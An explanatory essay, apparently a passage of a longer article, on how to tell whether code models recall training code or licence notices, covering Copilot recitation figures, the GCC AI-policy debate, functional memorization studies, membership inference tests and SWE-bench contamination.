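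This is weak evidence about paths. The comment may have helped more than the path did, and the researchers also lowered the temperature, which makes the output less random. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the prompted model did worse, scoring 49.5% instead of 52.7%. The slides *Open and responsible development of Large Language Models for code* (Li, 2023) report no similar gain for StarCoderBase, which the researchers trained further on Python to make StarCoder. StarCoderBase was trained on the same path markers, so a path evidently doesn't improve every model trained on them. The later version of the paper omits the prompted score from its comparison.

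### The argument on the GCC mailing list

Almost five years after GitHub's study, its figures came up in a dispute over AI-written contributions to GCC, the GNU compiler collection. On 17 April, Christopher Albert wrote to the GCC mailing list (2026) that AI tools had made it possible to fix many bugs, and warned against an overly strict policy. Jonathan Wakely, who had helped draft a policy, asked how a contributor could attest that a model's output wasn't "copied almost verbatim from another project".

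Albert replied that contributors take legal responsibility when they sign off a patch, whether they typed it, pasted it or generated it. Albert also thought the risk was small. GitHub had found 41 verbatim reproductions in 453,780 suggestions, about 0.009%, and Albert described almost all of them as boilerplate, common headers and standard idioms, which copyright wouldn't normally protect. With code as specialised as GCC's, a model would most likely reproduce GCC itself or another free compiler, nearly all of which have compatible licences. If copied code did get in, the project could add an attribution or rewrite it.

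Wakely answered on the GCC mailing list that people who type or paste code know they have done so, and asked, "If the LLM copied it from elsewhere, how would you know?" He dismissed the GitHub figures as reassurance from the company selling the tool, and cited a paper on extracting copyrighted books from models. Another participant objected that the researchers in that paper had told the model to continue a text verbatim. The objection is fair, because a model's ability to recite a book on request doesn't show how often it recites code when asked to fix a bug.

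Albert's summary makes GitHub's study sound more reassuring than it is. Ziegler removed the standard idioms before counting 41 recitations, so idioms can't account for those. Text that appears in hundreds of files can still be under copyright, since people copy useful code widely. The 0.009% is a share of individual suggestions, most of them presumably short. A long patch is equivalent to many suggestions, so it would be more likely to include a recitation.

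Wakely's argument about what a contributor can know is stronger than Albert's. A low average rate may justify accepting the risk, but it doesn't let a contributor vouch for a particular patch. Albert accepted the risk as the person signing off, and Wakely replied that the project didn't have to accept it.

A week later, according to GCC, the project's steering committee approved a working group on AI policy, led by Wakely. lechynte (2026) reports in *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* that the committee announced a policy on 29 July. Under its *AI Policy*, GCC for now declines "legally significant" contributions that contain or derive from AI-generated text, but maintainers may accept AI-generated test cases. lechynte puts the threshold for legal significance at roughly 15 lines. Under this rule, reviewers don't have to work out whether a model copied anything,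 and a stray notice doesn't affect whether a contribution is accepted.

### Copied code under a habitual notice

A model can write notices out of habit and still copy the code underneath. If the habit view is right, a stray notice is evidence of neither copying nor originality. Suppose one in twenty of the files a model writes for some kind of task contains copied code. If the model adds stray notices purely by habit, regardless of the code, then one in twenty of the files with stray notices also contains copied code. A reviewer who accepts the habit view therefore faces the same risk of copying as before seeing the notice. Stripping headers from the training data could weaken the habit without changing this risk.

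The size of the risk depends on the model and the task. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares the open model OLMo-3-32B with a reference model on Python functions from OLMo's training data. OLMo completed 1.6% of the functions almost word for word, but the reference model did the same for 1.2%. Only 0.5% met the test for counterfactual memorization, which means that OLMo reproduced them closely and the reference model didn't. The reference model may have matched functions because it had seen nearly identical code elsewhere, or because they were boilerplate that any good model could predict from the context. In either case, most of the close matches were not specific to OLMo's training, which supports the habit view for code as well as for notices.

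Recent results for leading models are less comfortable. The benchmark *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents build 186 programs from specifications, each based on a public GitHub repository. To look for copying, its developers took every run of 12 consecutive tokens in the generated code and measured what share of them also occurred in the original:

containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|,

where G₁₂ is the collection of 12-token runs in the generated code and R₁₂ is the same for the reference code. Three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, exceeded 50% on between 24 and 30 tasks each, or 13% to 16% of them. They exceeded 75% on 8 to 13 tasks. Eight other models never passed 50%.

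Three of the models overlapped with the originals much more than the other eight did, and memorization explains this more naturally than convention does. Short runs of tokens can match by convention, and a specification may leave little choice about some parts of a program, but all the models worked on the same tasks, so convention alone would not easily explain the difference. People use these three models for real work. Even if one of them adds a header to a program out of habit, the program may still be largely somebody else's.

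The setting also affects the code and the notice together. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) describes tests in which ChatGPT wrote methods (functions belonging to a class) that already existed in copyleft Java projects. Given only a method's first line and its description, it usually wrote code quite different from the original. Adding the rest of the class made no difference for most methods, but increased the chance of similar code overall. This is compatible with GitHub's earlier finding that Copilot recited most when it lacked specific context, because the context added here came from the project whose code the model might recall.

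The habit view explains standard wording, which a model may put above any file, better than it explains the OCaml case. Shinwell's name is a good guess only for a narrow subject on which few people have written code. The details that would lead a model to that name, such as the compiler, the debugging format and the style of the surrounding files, would also make it more likely to recall Shinwell's code.

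## How to tell recalled code from generalised code

When a stray notice appears above code, the model may have recalled the code, the notice, both or neither. Even if it recalled both, they may have come from different files. In the best-known case of Copilot reproducing somebody's code, the combination of notice and code was misleading.

### The wrong licence on a famous function

In 2021 the programmer Armin Ronacher posted an example on Twitter in which Copilot reproduced a function from the video game Quake III Arena, including its comments. The game's source code is under the GPL, but Copilot supplied a different licence notice. DeVault (2022) points out in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* that the notice named a V. Petkov, who had not written the function, and that its terms were much weaker than the GPL's.

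DeVault, who founded a company that competes with GitHub, acknowledges that the prompt was deliberately suggestive. It included "float Q_", the start of the first line of the function programmers know as the "fast inverse square root". The example therefore shows what Copilot could reproduce, but not how often it reproduced code in ordinary work.

The function computes 1/√x, which games need constantly for lighting. Rose-Hulman's *Fast Inverse Square Root* prints the original and dates the trick to the 1970s. The code treats the bits of x as if they were a whole number, halves that number, and subtracts the result from the constant 0x5f3759df. Read as a decimal number again, the bits give a rough estimate y of the answer. One step of Newton's method then improves it:

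y_new = y (1.5 − 0.5 · x · y²).

A good programmer or model could derive this formula without having seen Quake. The exact constant is much harder to explain that way, because neighbouring values work about as well. The comments are even more arbitrary. One reads "evil floating point bit level hacking", and another, near the end, is a second improvement step that somebody commented out. The problem requires none of these details, so Copilot must have recalled them.

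The origin of the notice is less clear. Programmers have copied and adapted the Quake function for decades, often in files with their own names at the top. In *sqrt.h*, a file in the data analysis software of the physics laboratory CERN, Piparo, Hauth and Innocente (2012) describe their functions as "born on" the Quake one. The header gives their names and the LGPL, a less restrictive relative of the GPL. Copilot's training data may have included a similar file in which someone called Petkov had put a notice above the Quake code. Copilot could then have recalled the notice and the function together, including the mistake. Or it may have recalled only the function and generated a typical notice to go with it. DeVault doesn't trace the name, so both explanations remain possible. Either way, a reader who trusted the notice would have credited the wrong person and followed the wrong licence terms.

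### Why similarity is not enough

The Quake function is an easy case because it is so peculiar. Ordinary code can match a training file just because both follow the same conventions, and the surrounding code can also make it predictable. Given a class with methods called "add", "remove" and "count", a model can often predict what the next method will contain.

A longer match is usually better evidence of recall, but no single length threshold works for all code. Fifty lines of settings for a popular library may just follow convention, while a single unusual constant can reveal the source. A reviewer therefore needs a baseline estimate of how likely a similar model would be to write the same thing if it had never seen the file.

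Counterfactual memorization supplies that baseline. Zhang and colleagues introduced the measure for language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). In the notation of *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), which restates the definition, it is

mem(x) = E[L(A(S), x)] − E[L(A(S′), x)].

Here x is a training example, S is a random part of the training data that includes x, and S′ is a random part that does not. A is the training procedure, so A(S) is the model trained on S. L measures how accurately a model predicts x, for example as the share of tokens it gets right. E is an average over many choices of data and many training runs, because two runs on the same data can give slightly different models.

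Suppose that models trained with a certain file predict 99% of the tokens in its MIT licence, and that models trained without the file also predict 99%. The difference is zero, so by this measure the models have not memorized that copy of the licence. If the figures for a table of sales rates in the same file are 95% and 60%, the difference is 0.35, and the models owe much of their accuracy to that file. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

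Training two sets of models for every document would be too expensive. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 models on overlapping random subsets and used them for every document. For each one, they compared the models whose subset included it with those whose subset did not. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the texts that scored high on this comparison tended to be unconventional, such as passages in capital letters, tables, bullet lists and multilingual text. The models were orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-3, so the experiment is more useful for demonstrating the method than for estimating how much today's models memorize.

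The measure can miss recall of widely copied code. Each copy of the Quake function would score close to zero, as a common licence would, even though Copilot plainly recalled the function. To detect this kind of recall, researchers have to leave every version of the function out of the training data at once and see whether the model can still work it out by itself. Leaving out one repository only shows whether the model depended on that repository. A maintainer worried about a licence may need both results.

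### Recalled logic in different words

A model can also recall what a piece of code does without recalling how its author wrote it. This is called functional memorization, and a text search will usually miss it because the code's names, layout and structure have changed. Researchers at Meta and Imperial College London used a counterfactual comparison to measure it in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (June 2026).

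Retraining large models without particular functions was too expensive, so the researchers used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For OLMo-3, the reference model was the checkpoint after pretraining, and the target was the same model after midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data. The target had therefore trained on the functions in the midtraining data, while the reference had not, or had trained on them less often. The researchers compared StarCoder with StarCoderBase in the same way. For CrystalCoder, another open code model, the reference was a checkpoint from before the last stage of training, and the target was the final version.

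The researchers sampled functions of 10 to 50 lines from the data that only the target model had trained on at that stage. A small language model then selected those with meaningful logic that an owner might want to protect, such as pricing rules or internal thresholds. Its instructions excluded textbook algorithms and coursework. Only 7% to 10% of the functions passed this filter, and the researchers kept 5,000 for most of the test sets. They gave each model a function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and had the model write the rest.

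To compare behaviour, they ran the original function and the generated one on the same inputs and counted how often the results agreed:

SIM_func(x, x*) = (1/N) ∑ₖ 1[Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(x*, Iₖ)].

In this formula, x is the original function, x* is the generated one, and Iₖ is one of N test inputs. Exec stands for everything observable about a run, including the value returned, any error, printed text and changes to files. The bracket is 1 if the two runs agree completely and 0 otherwise. A function that agrees with the original on eight of ten inputs scores 0.8.

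Functions from real projects are difficult to run because they often need a database, a web service or other parts of their program. The researchers had Claude Code build a suitable environment for each function and invent ten varied inputs. They accepted a function only if at least eight inputs worked, the inputs ran at least 80% of the original's lines, and the original gave at least two different outputs. About 90% of the functions met these requirements, or 80% of those written in Rust. Without an agent, only 12.8% of the Python functions in one test set met them, even with set-up code from the same language model and one attempt at correcting it.

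The researchers counted a function as functionally memorized if it met three conditions, where x_T is the target's version and x_R is the reference's:

- The target's version behaves like the original: SIM_func(x, x_T) ≥ 0.8.
- The target's version does not closely match the original's text: SIM_text(x, x_T) < 0.75.
- The reference's version does not behave like the original: SIM_func(x, x_R) < 0.8.

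The measure of text similarity is BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared runs of one to four tokens. The behavioural threshold of 0.8 allows small differences, such as returning zero where the original reports an error.

### The commission rates of three Bulgarian cities

The paper's main example is a Python function that calculates a salesperson's commission. The models received only its opening line, which named the function and its two inputs, a city and a sales volume. The line included no specific city or rates.

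The original has rates for Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv in sales bands that end at 500, 1,000 and 10,000, with a further rate above 10,000. The midtrained OLMo-3-32B wrote a function with the same cities and bands. The reference model used four American cities and gave each a single rate.

| Version | Cities | Example of its rates | Structure | Inputs with the same result as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
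| Original | Sofia, Varna, Plovdiv | Varna: 4.5%, 7.5%, 10%, 13% | A loop over pairs of limits and rates | – |
| Target | Sofia, Varna, Plovdiv | Varna: 4.5%, 7.5%, 10%, 13% | A chain of conditions that picks a rate by position | 80% |
| Reference | New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Houston | New York: 5% at any volume | A separate condition for each city | 0% |

The BLEU score between the original and the target's version was only 0.26, so a text search with a threshold of 0.75 would have missed the match. The target's version only just reached the threshold for behaviour. It left out the error messages for unknown cities and negative sales, which probably explains why it didn't score 100%.

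Programming skill alone couldn't lead a model from the word "city" to the commission rates of Varna, so the target must have learned them during training. But the example doesn't show that it learned them from this file. The researchers found other functions in the midtraining data with very similar logic in different forms, and published three of them. The model could have learned the rates from any or all of these.

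### How often it happened

Across all models and languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of the filtered functions were functionally memorized. For OLMo-3-32B the range was 1.0% to 3.4%, with the highest rates in Rust and C and about half those rates in Java and Go. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, trained on the same data, ranged from 0.7% to 2.8%. The larger model's rate was 20% to 70% higher, depending on the test set. StarCoder and CrystalCoder were at 0.3% to 0.5%, though the researchers note that weaker models write fewer working functions and so have fewer chances to reproduce the logic of a training example.

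Text matching missed 92.2% of the functions whose behaviour OLMo-3-32B had reproduced. Of the functions it did flag, 66.9% did not behave like the original, and many of those shared only boilerplate or documentation with it. This matters for stray notices because two unrelated files can also share a licence.

Some of these mismatches still involved recall. One original function requested ratings from the book site Goodreads and contained a secret key. The target reproduced the web address, the form of the request and the code for reading the reply almost word for word, but replaced the key, the most identifying detail in the file, with a variable called GOODREADS_API_KEY. Its BLEU score was 0.88, but it didn't match the original on any of the inputs because the key was missing.

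The researchers also counted near-duplicates of each function in OLMo-3's midtraining data. They distinguished textual duplicates, which share much of their wording, from semantic duplicates, which a separate model rated as very similar in meaning although the wording differed. The averages for Python were:

| Functions, by how the target reproduced them | Textual duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
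|---|---|---|
| Close match in text | 4.76 | 54.66 |
| Same behaviour, different text | 0.89 | 83.17 |
| Neither | 0.22 | 13.78 |

A statistical model that included both counts gave the same result in all five languages. Textual duplicates mainly predicted close textual matches, and semantic duplicates predicted matching behaviour in different words. This is a correlation, but the likely explanation is that a model can learn a wording it trains on many times, but can lower its loss on eighty different versions of the same rules only by learning the rules. Removing duplicate text from the training data, as most developers do, would therefore not prevent functional memorization.

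### How far the comparison can be trusted

The reference models are imperfect stand-ins for a model that never saw the function. Midtraining added far more data than the sampled functions, and it improved OLMo-3-32B's programming. On the programming test HumanEval, the target solved 84 of 164 problems and the reference 61. The target may have got some functions right that the reference didn't through better skill rather than recall. The researchers acknowledge this and tried to limit the problem by leaving out descriptions of what each function should do.

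One of their own examples shows why the concern is serious. A Rust function combines a key with a number, computes a hash (a string of characters calculated from the text) and, if the hash starts with five zeros, returns the next two characters. The target wrote working code for this. The reference also used the right hash and checked for five zeros, but it called an outdated version of the hashing library and returned the wrong pair of values. It scored zero, so the function counted as memorized by the target alone. Yet the reference could evidently produce most of the logic, and it failed partly because it lacked the skill to write the code correctly.

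The function also solves a puzzle from the 2016 edition of Advent of Code, a series of programming puzzles whose solutions many people publish each December. The filter's instructions listed Advent of Code as something to exclude. Two other published examples are also familiar exercises. One calculates speeding fines with an allowance for the driver's birthday, and the other identifies the brand of a credit card. The commission rates look like an exercise too. These examples make the measured recall rates a poor estimate of how often models leak business secrets, though they don't weaken the evidence that the models recalled the rules. They also make it harder to trace a rule to its source, since a rule from a public exercise may have reached the model through hundreds of students' solutions.

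Other flaws would make the rates too low. Some of the midtraining data had also appeared in pretraining, so the reference model had already been trained on some of the code that was supposed to be new to it. If both models recalled a function, the comparison counted it as one a model could produce without training on it. A generated function with one small bug could also fail the behavioural test even if it contained most of the original's logic.

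Running an agent on each function in a suspicious file is slow, taking two minutes per function on average in Python and up to five in Rust. The researchers therefore tested whether a language model could judge equivalence just by reading the two functions. The best model identified 68% of the true matches when it wrongly flagged 1% of the non-matching functions, compared with 26% to 29% for text-based measures. But only 89 of the 4,510 functions were true matches. At these rates the model would correctly flag about 61 functions and wrongly flag about 44, so roughly four in ten of its warnings would be false. It also needs the original function for comparison, which a reviewer who has only a name may not be able to find.

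### Whether recall has its own place in the network

Comparing outputs is an indirect way to detect recall. If recall and general ability used different parts of a network, researchers might be able to inspect a model to see which part produced a given line.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found that recall and generalisation can be partly separated. They studied OLMo-2, whose training data is public. Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when someone shifts the model's weights in a particular direction. For a single memorised passage, the loss can rise very sharply in a few directions, but these directions differ between passages, so the effect largely disappears in an average over many texts. The average curvature stays high in directions that the model uses for all kinds of text.

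They estimated this average curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. They then ranked the directions in the weights of three layers by curvature and kept the most curved ones, which together accounted for 60% of the total. They set the weights' components in all other directions to zero. The procedure needs no list of memorized passages, although they used such passages to choose which layers to edit.

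Before the edit, the 7-billion-parameter model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. On memorized historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method that learns from examples of memorized text still left 60% of the quotations intact. The edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
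|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model reasoned word for word as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit impaired recall of rare facts much more than common ones. The model named countries' largest cities about as well as before, but its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

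The results for facts are the most relevant to names in licence headers. That Mark Shinwell works on debugging information for OCaml is a rare fact, much like who runs a particular company. If models store both kinds of fact in the same way, producing his name would depend on the narrow, specialised directions that also support recitation, even if the model hasn't memorised any of his code. A reviewer who found activity in those directions then couldn't tell whether the model had recalled a program or only a name.

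The separation is also a matter of degree. In one layer of the unedited model, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text. A difference that size is useful across thousands of passages, but it would be a poor test of whether a single header was memorized.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) examined language models that had memorized wrong answers in reasoning tasks, and traced the circuits (sets of internal connections) that the models used. The circuits for solving new problems appeared to be subsets of the circuits for recalling memorized answers, which suggests that memorization builds on general ability. This is compatible with Goodfire's results. If recall needs the general machinery and something extra, removing the extra part would stop the recitation and leave most reasoning intact. But the general machinery would be active during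 both recall and reasoning, so its activity would not show that the model had worked something out afresh.

Attempts to remove specific memories by further training also suggest that the separation is incomplete. The Meta and Imperial College researchers tried this with 275 Python functions that OLMo-3-32B had memorized. Training the model only to avoid its memorized versions could reduce memorization to the reference model's level, but a combined measure of usefulness fell to about 75% of its original value. Training it to prefer a different function in each case worked better. When another model had written the replacements, usefulness stayed above 90% and memorization still fell meaningfully. Every method that reduced memorization also made the model somewhat less useful.

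### A proposal for testing notices

The counterfactual method could be applied to notices as well as code. As a proposal, consider an experiment with OxCaml, the fork that contains Shinwell's debugging code. Researchers would start from a checkpoint of an open model, ideally one whose earlier training data contained neither OxCaml nor copies of its files. They would then continue training it in four versions:

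| Version | OxCaml's headers | OxCaml's code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Included | Included |
| B | Removed | Included |
| C | Included, above unrelated OCaml code | Removed |
| D | Removed | Removed |

Unrelated OCaml code would make up the difference, so that all four versions trained on about the same amount of OCaml. This would avoid a weakness of the checkpoint comparisons, in which the target model was also better at programming. Each version would need several training runs to average out chance differences.

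The researchers would then ask every version to write new files about debugging information, without access to OxCaml or the web. They would measure the notice and the code separately. For the notice, they could measure the probability the model gives to "Mark Shinwell" where a header names its author. For the code, they could use the tests for textual and functional memorization.

If version C wrote the name about as often as version A, the model would have needed only the headers to learn the association, and the name alone would be poor evidence that it had recalled the program. If version A reproduced OxCaml's logic and version B did so equally often, reproducing the code would not depend on the header, and version B would be copying without leaving the author's name.

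Version A would also allow a direct test of the two views of stray notices. Researchers could compare how often recalled code appears in files with Shinwell's name and in files without it:

R = P(recalled code | stray notice) / P(recalled code | no stray notice).

A value of R near 1 would support the habit view, and a value of 10 would justify treating every such notice as a warning. Measuring R directly could take a very large sample: if one file in a thousand had a stray notice, collecting a hundred such files would mean generating about 100,000. An experiment that needs fewer files would insert the notice at the top of half of them and let the model continue. This would show whether the notice itself prompts the model to recall the code, but not how often the two occur together naturally.

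Shinwell also contributed to the original OCaml compiler, so some of its files probably have his name in their headers. If those files stayed in the training data, even version D could learn the name. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment without those files to find out whether the association came from OxCaml, the original compiler, or both.

Outsiders could run this experiment on an open model but not on Claude or ChatGPT, because they don't have those models' training data or intermediate checkpoints. Anthropic and OpenAI could run it on their own models. A result from an open model would still give reviewers a first estimate of R, which they need to decide how much a name like Shinwell's should count against the code beneath it.

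## What a trace can prove about the training data

AI companies rarely publish lists of the files they train on, so a developer who suspects that a company used a particular repository has little evidence except the model's output. A familiar name or file path in that output is stronger evidence if the model was unlikely to write it without training on that repository.

Forensic scientists express this as a likelihood ratio. For a trace in generated code and a file that might be its source, it is

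LR = P(trace | the file was in the training data) / P(trace | the file was not in the training data).

The odds after seeing the trace are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. If someone thinks it equally likely that a file was or wasn't in the training data, a trace with a ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. For someone who started at odds of 1 to 9, the same trace raises them only to 1 to 3, or 25%.

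### Three traces and their ratios

Suppose a model writes a new file, and an investigator finds something in it that also appears in a certain GPL-licensed file. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Trace | Probability if the file was in the training data | Probability if it was not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPL text | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| The name of a developer well known in one ecosystem | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
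| A random 128-bit identifier | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 3 × 10³⁶ |

The GPL text has a ratio of 1 because adding or removing one file makes no difference to how well a model can reproduce it. In *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code*, Popescu (2025) analysed 514 million files from public datasets used to train models. Of these, 171 million opened with a comment, and 16 million of those comments put the code under a copyleft licence.

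The ratio for the name depends on what the investigator wants to know. If the question is whether the model trained on one particular file, and the developer wrote many other public files, the model could have learned the name from those, so even a ratio of 3 may be too high. If the question is whether the model trained on any of the developer's work, the second probability might be 0.001 instead of 0.1, which gives a ratio of 300. A name can therefore be good evidence that the model trained on some of a person's work but poor evidence that it trained on a given file. In the OCaml case, a model inventing a name would almost never produce the right developer and employer, so the ratio against invention is very large, but the ratio between OxCaml and the original compiler as the source could be close to 1.

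A 128-bit identifier has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so luck is not a plausible explanation even if the model reproduces the identifier in only 1% of attempts. But the model may have seen the identifier outside its training data. An agent may have opened the file during the task, or someone may have pasted part of it into the conversation. If there is one chance in 10,000 that this happened and the identifier ended up in the output, the ratio falls to about 100, which is still strong evidence but far below the figure in the table. The investigator can rule out these explanations by testing the model in a fresh conversation without tools.

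No ratio can distinguish a file from its exact copies, because a fork contains the same identifier as the original and the model is equally likely to reproduce it whichever of the two it trained on. Such copies are common. Popescu found 38 million exact duplicates of code under strong copyleft licences in the datasets, although dataset developers often choose repositories by their licence. Copyleft code can still get in when somebody copies a GPL file into a repository labelled MIT. A developer whose GPL code turns up in a model's output may therefore have good evidence that the company trained on the code, but much weaker evidence that the company took it from their repository.

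### Testing for a project's names and comments

An investigator can prompt a model for traces instead of waiting for one to appear by chance. *Trained Without My Consent* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) describes TraWiC, a membership inference tool that tries to elicit the parts of a program that its author chose freely. It hides one variable, function or class name, string, comment or docstring at a time, and the model fills the gap using everything before and after it. A name must match the original exactly to count as a hit, while a string or comment only has to be similar. A classifier trained on files of known status then uses the share of hits of each kind to predict whether the file was in the training data.

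According to earlier work, the chance of two developers choosing the same name for the same variable is only 6.9%. A model has an advantage over a second developer, though, because it can see the rest of the file. For example, it could guess that a variable in a function called "calculate_average" is called "average" without having memorized the code.

The main test used SantaCoder, a small open model whose training data is public. The sample contained 9,409 Python files from 263 projects, and 1,866 files had not been in the training data. The researchers also fine-tuned two general models, Llama-2 and Mistral, on about half of 51 newer repositories and used the rest as a comparison. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate.

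| What TraWiC judged | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single files, SantaCoder | 89.1% | 28.4% | 3.1 |
| Whole projects, SantaCoder, most sensitive setting | 99.2% | 97.1% | 1.02 |
| Single files, Llama-2 | 84.2% | 18.5% | 4.6 |
| Single files, Mistral | 88.4% | 15.1% | 5.8 |

A positive result for a single file is about as strong evidence as the developer's name in the earlier example. For whole projects, the most sensitive setting flags nearly everything. Majdinasab and colleagues don't find this alarming, since most of the projects in their sample had at least some files in the training data. But a developer checking one project learns nothing from a positive result that was almost certain either way. Even the project setting with the fewest false alarms for SantaCoder wrongly flagged 53% of the projects.

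Another problem with the SantaCoder result is that the classifier may have learned partly to recognise poorly commented files. This version of SantaCoder was trained only on files with a comment-to-code ratio between 1% and 80%, and the files outside the training data were the ones this filter had removed. A file with hardly any comments can't produce many comment hits. Recognising such files would be no help with a file left out for another reason.

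The tests on Llama-2 and Mistral avoid this problem, but fine-tuning made them easier, because the models were trained on each file three times in the same fill-in-the-gap format as the test. A file that appeared only once or twice among trillions of training tokens would be much harder to detect.

TraWiC also depends on the names and comments surviving. When the researchers discarded 90% of the hits to imitate training data with disguised names and comments, accuracy on SantaCoder's files fell to 51%.

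### Tests based on the model's predictions

Other membership tests use the probabilities a model assigns to a text, which should be higher for text it was trained on. These tests are harder to apply to code, because any model trained on a programming language can predict much of the code in that language, including code it wasn't trained on.

SynPrune, a test that Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, introduced in November 2025, tries to remove the predictable part. The researchers compiled 47 rules of Python syntax under which one token requires another or makes it very likely, as an opening bracket requires a closing one. These rules covered 38.4% of the tokens in their test functions. SynPrune leaves those tokens out and averages the model's surprise over the rest:

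score(x) = −(1/|K|) ∑ᵢ log p(xᵢ),

where K is the set of remaining tokens and the sum runs over K.

The evaluation used 1,000 Python functions from the Pile, a public dataset on which all four tested models had trained, and 1,000 from repositories created in 2024 or later, after the models' release. The researchers searched GitHub to check that the newer functions weren't copies of older ones. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a test ranks a random function from the training data above a random one from outside it, so guessing would score 50%.

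| Test | Pythia 2.8B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | StableLM-Alpha 3B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynPrune | 61.3% | 59.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% |
| Average surprise over all tokens | 38.4% | 43.7% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| ZLib, a compression-based test | 33.2% | 35.5% | 32.0% | 35.7% |
| ZLib with its ranking reversed | 66.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% | 64.3% |

The last row is 100% minus the row above, and it beats SynPrune on every model. A score far below 50% means that a test separates the two groups but labels them the wrong way round. Something other than membership must therefore distinguish the groups, and length is an obvious candidate. The functions from the Pile had 14 lines on average and the newer ones had 25. A longer function gives a model more context, so the model's average surprise tends to be lower, whether or not it trained on the function.

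SynPrune's errors fit this explanation. At the chosen thresholds, it missed 0% to 19% of the training functions with up to 55 tokens, but 66% to 87% of the longer ones. The paper's decision rule, as printed, also counts a function as training data when its score is above the threshold, which means the model found it more surprising. If the researchers applied the rule that way, much of SynPrune's lead over the older tests may come from reversing the ranking. In any case, an AUROC of about 60% would be weak evidence about a single file.

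These tests also need the probability of every token, which companies often don't provide for their leading models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a method that needs only the model's output. The tester gives the model the start of a text, samples several continuations and measures how much wording they share with the rest of the original text.

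Even a perfect continuation doesn't prove that the text was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) counts a text as part of the training data if the two share even one run of n tokens, and models may still complete text that falls outside this definition. A model can learn a passage from near-copies or piece it together from shorter fragments. This is a practical concern for code, which is often forked and adapted. A model could exactly reproduce one developer's version after training only on other versions.

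### File paths and fixes from a public benchmark

Some of the most detailed evidence about leading models comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Each task pairs a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change a human made in response. A model normally gets the project's files and must write a change that passes the tests.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the project's name and the issue report, without the project's files, and asked for the path of the file that needed changing. OpenAI's o3 was right in 76% of the benchmark's tasks. On 245 similar tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, the best result was 53%, according to the paper's summary. The gap remained when reports that mention the path were excluded, with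 o3 scoring 70% on the benchmark and 47% on the other projects.

A single correct path is weak evidence that the file was in the training data. Projects arrange their files sensibly, so a model can guess that a report about logging in to Django, a popular web framework, concerns a folder called "auth". Using the two headline figures as the probabilities gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Over hundreds of tasks, however, a gap this large between the figures is very unlikely to be luck. It is much easier to show that a model knows a collection of files unusually well than to show that any one of them was in its training data.

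The models had probably trained on NumPy and PyTorch too, so the gap doesn't separate trained from untrained code either. It suggests that the models had seen more of the benchmark's projects, or that those projects have more predictable layouts. Newer reports from the same 12 projects make a better comparison because the layout is the same, and the models scored lower on those as well. In a second test, the researchers removed the functions that needed fixing and asked the models to write them from little more than their names. On the benchmark, 34.9% of the five-token runs that Claude 4 Opus wrote matched the human version, compared with 18.2% on the newer tasks.

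Given only the lines before a fix, Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed section word for word in 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. This result is the hardest to interpret. Liang and colleagues report the test only for this benchmark, so there is no rate for unseen code to compare it with. A changed section can also be a single obvious line, which a model could write without having seen the fix.

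OpenAI looked for more specific recall in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). GPT-5 was given the task and the human fix, and had 15 turns to draw details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One judge model rated how much each response revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer itself. All three models reproduced the fix or task details in at least some cases. OpenAI published selected examples without an overall rate, so they show that recall happened but not how often.

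Two of the examples show how hard it is to name the source even when recall is obvious:

- Claude Opus 4.5 gave the path of a file in Astropy, a library for astronomers, and quoted a comment from it word for word. But the human fix *deleted* that comment, so it had been in the project's ordinary code beforehand. Any copy of the older version could have taught it to Claude, without the benchmark.
- Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix for a Django task, including line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. This looks like knowledge of the benchmark. Yet the identifier is made up of the project's name and the number of the original pull request, so a model that had trained on Django's development history might have made the connection.

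On another Django task, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a parameter that the task didn't specify and the approximate version that had introduced it. OpenAI traces this to a third kind of source, Django's release notes. A model can therefore reproduce a distinctive name from documentation without having retained the code.

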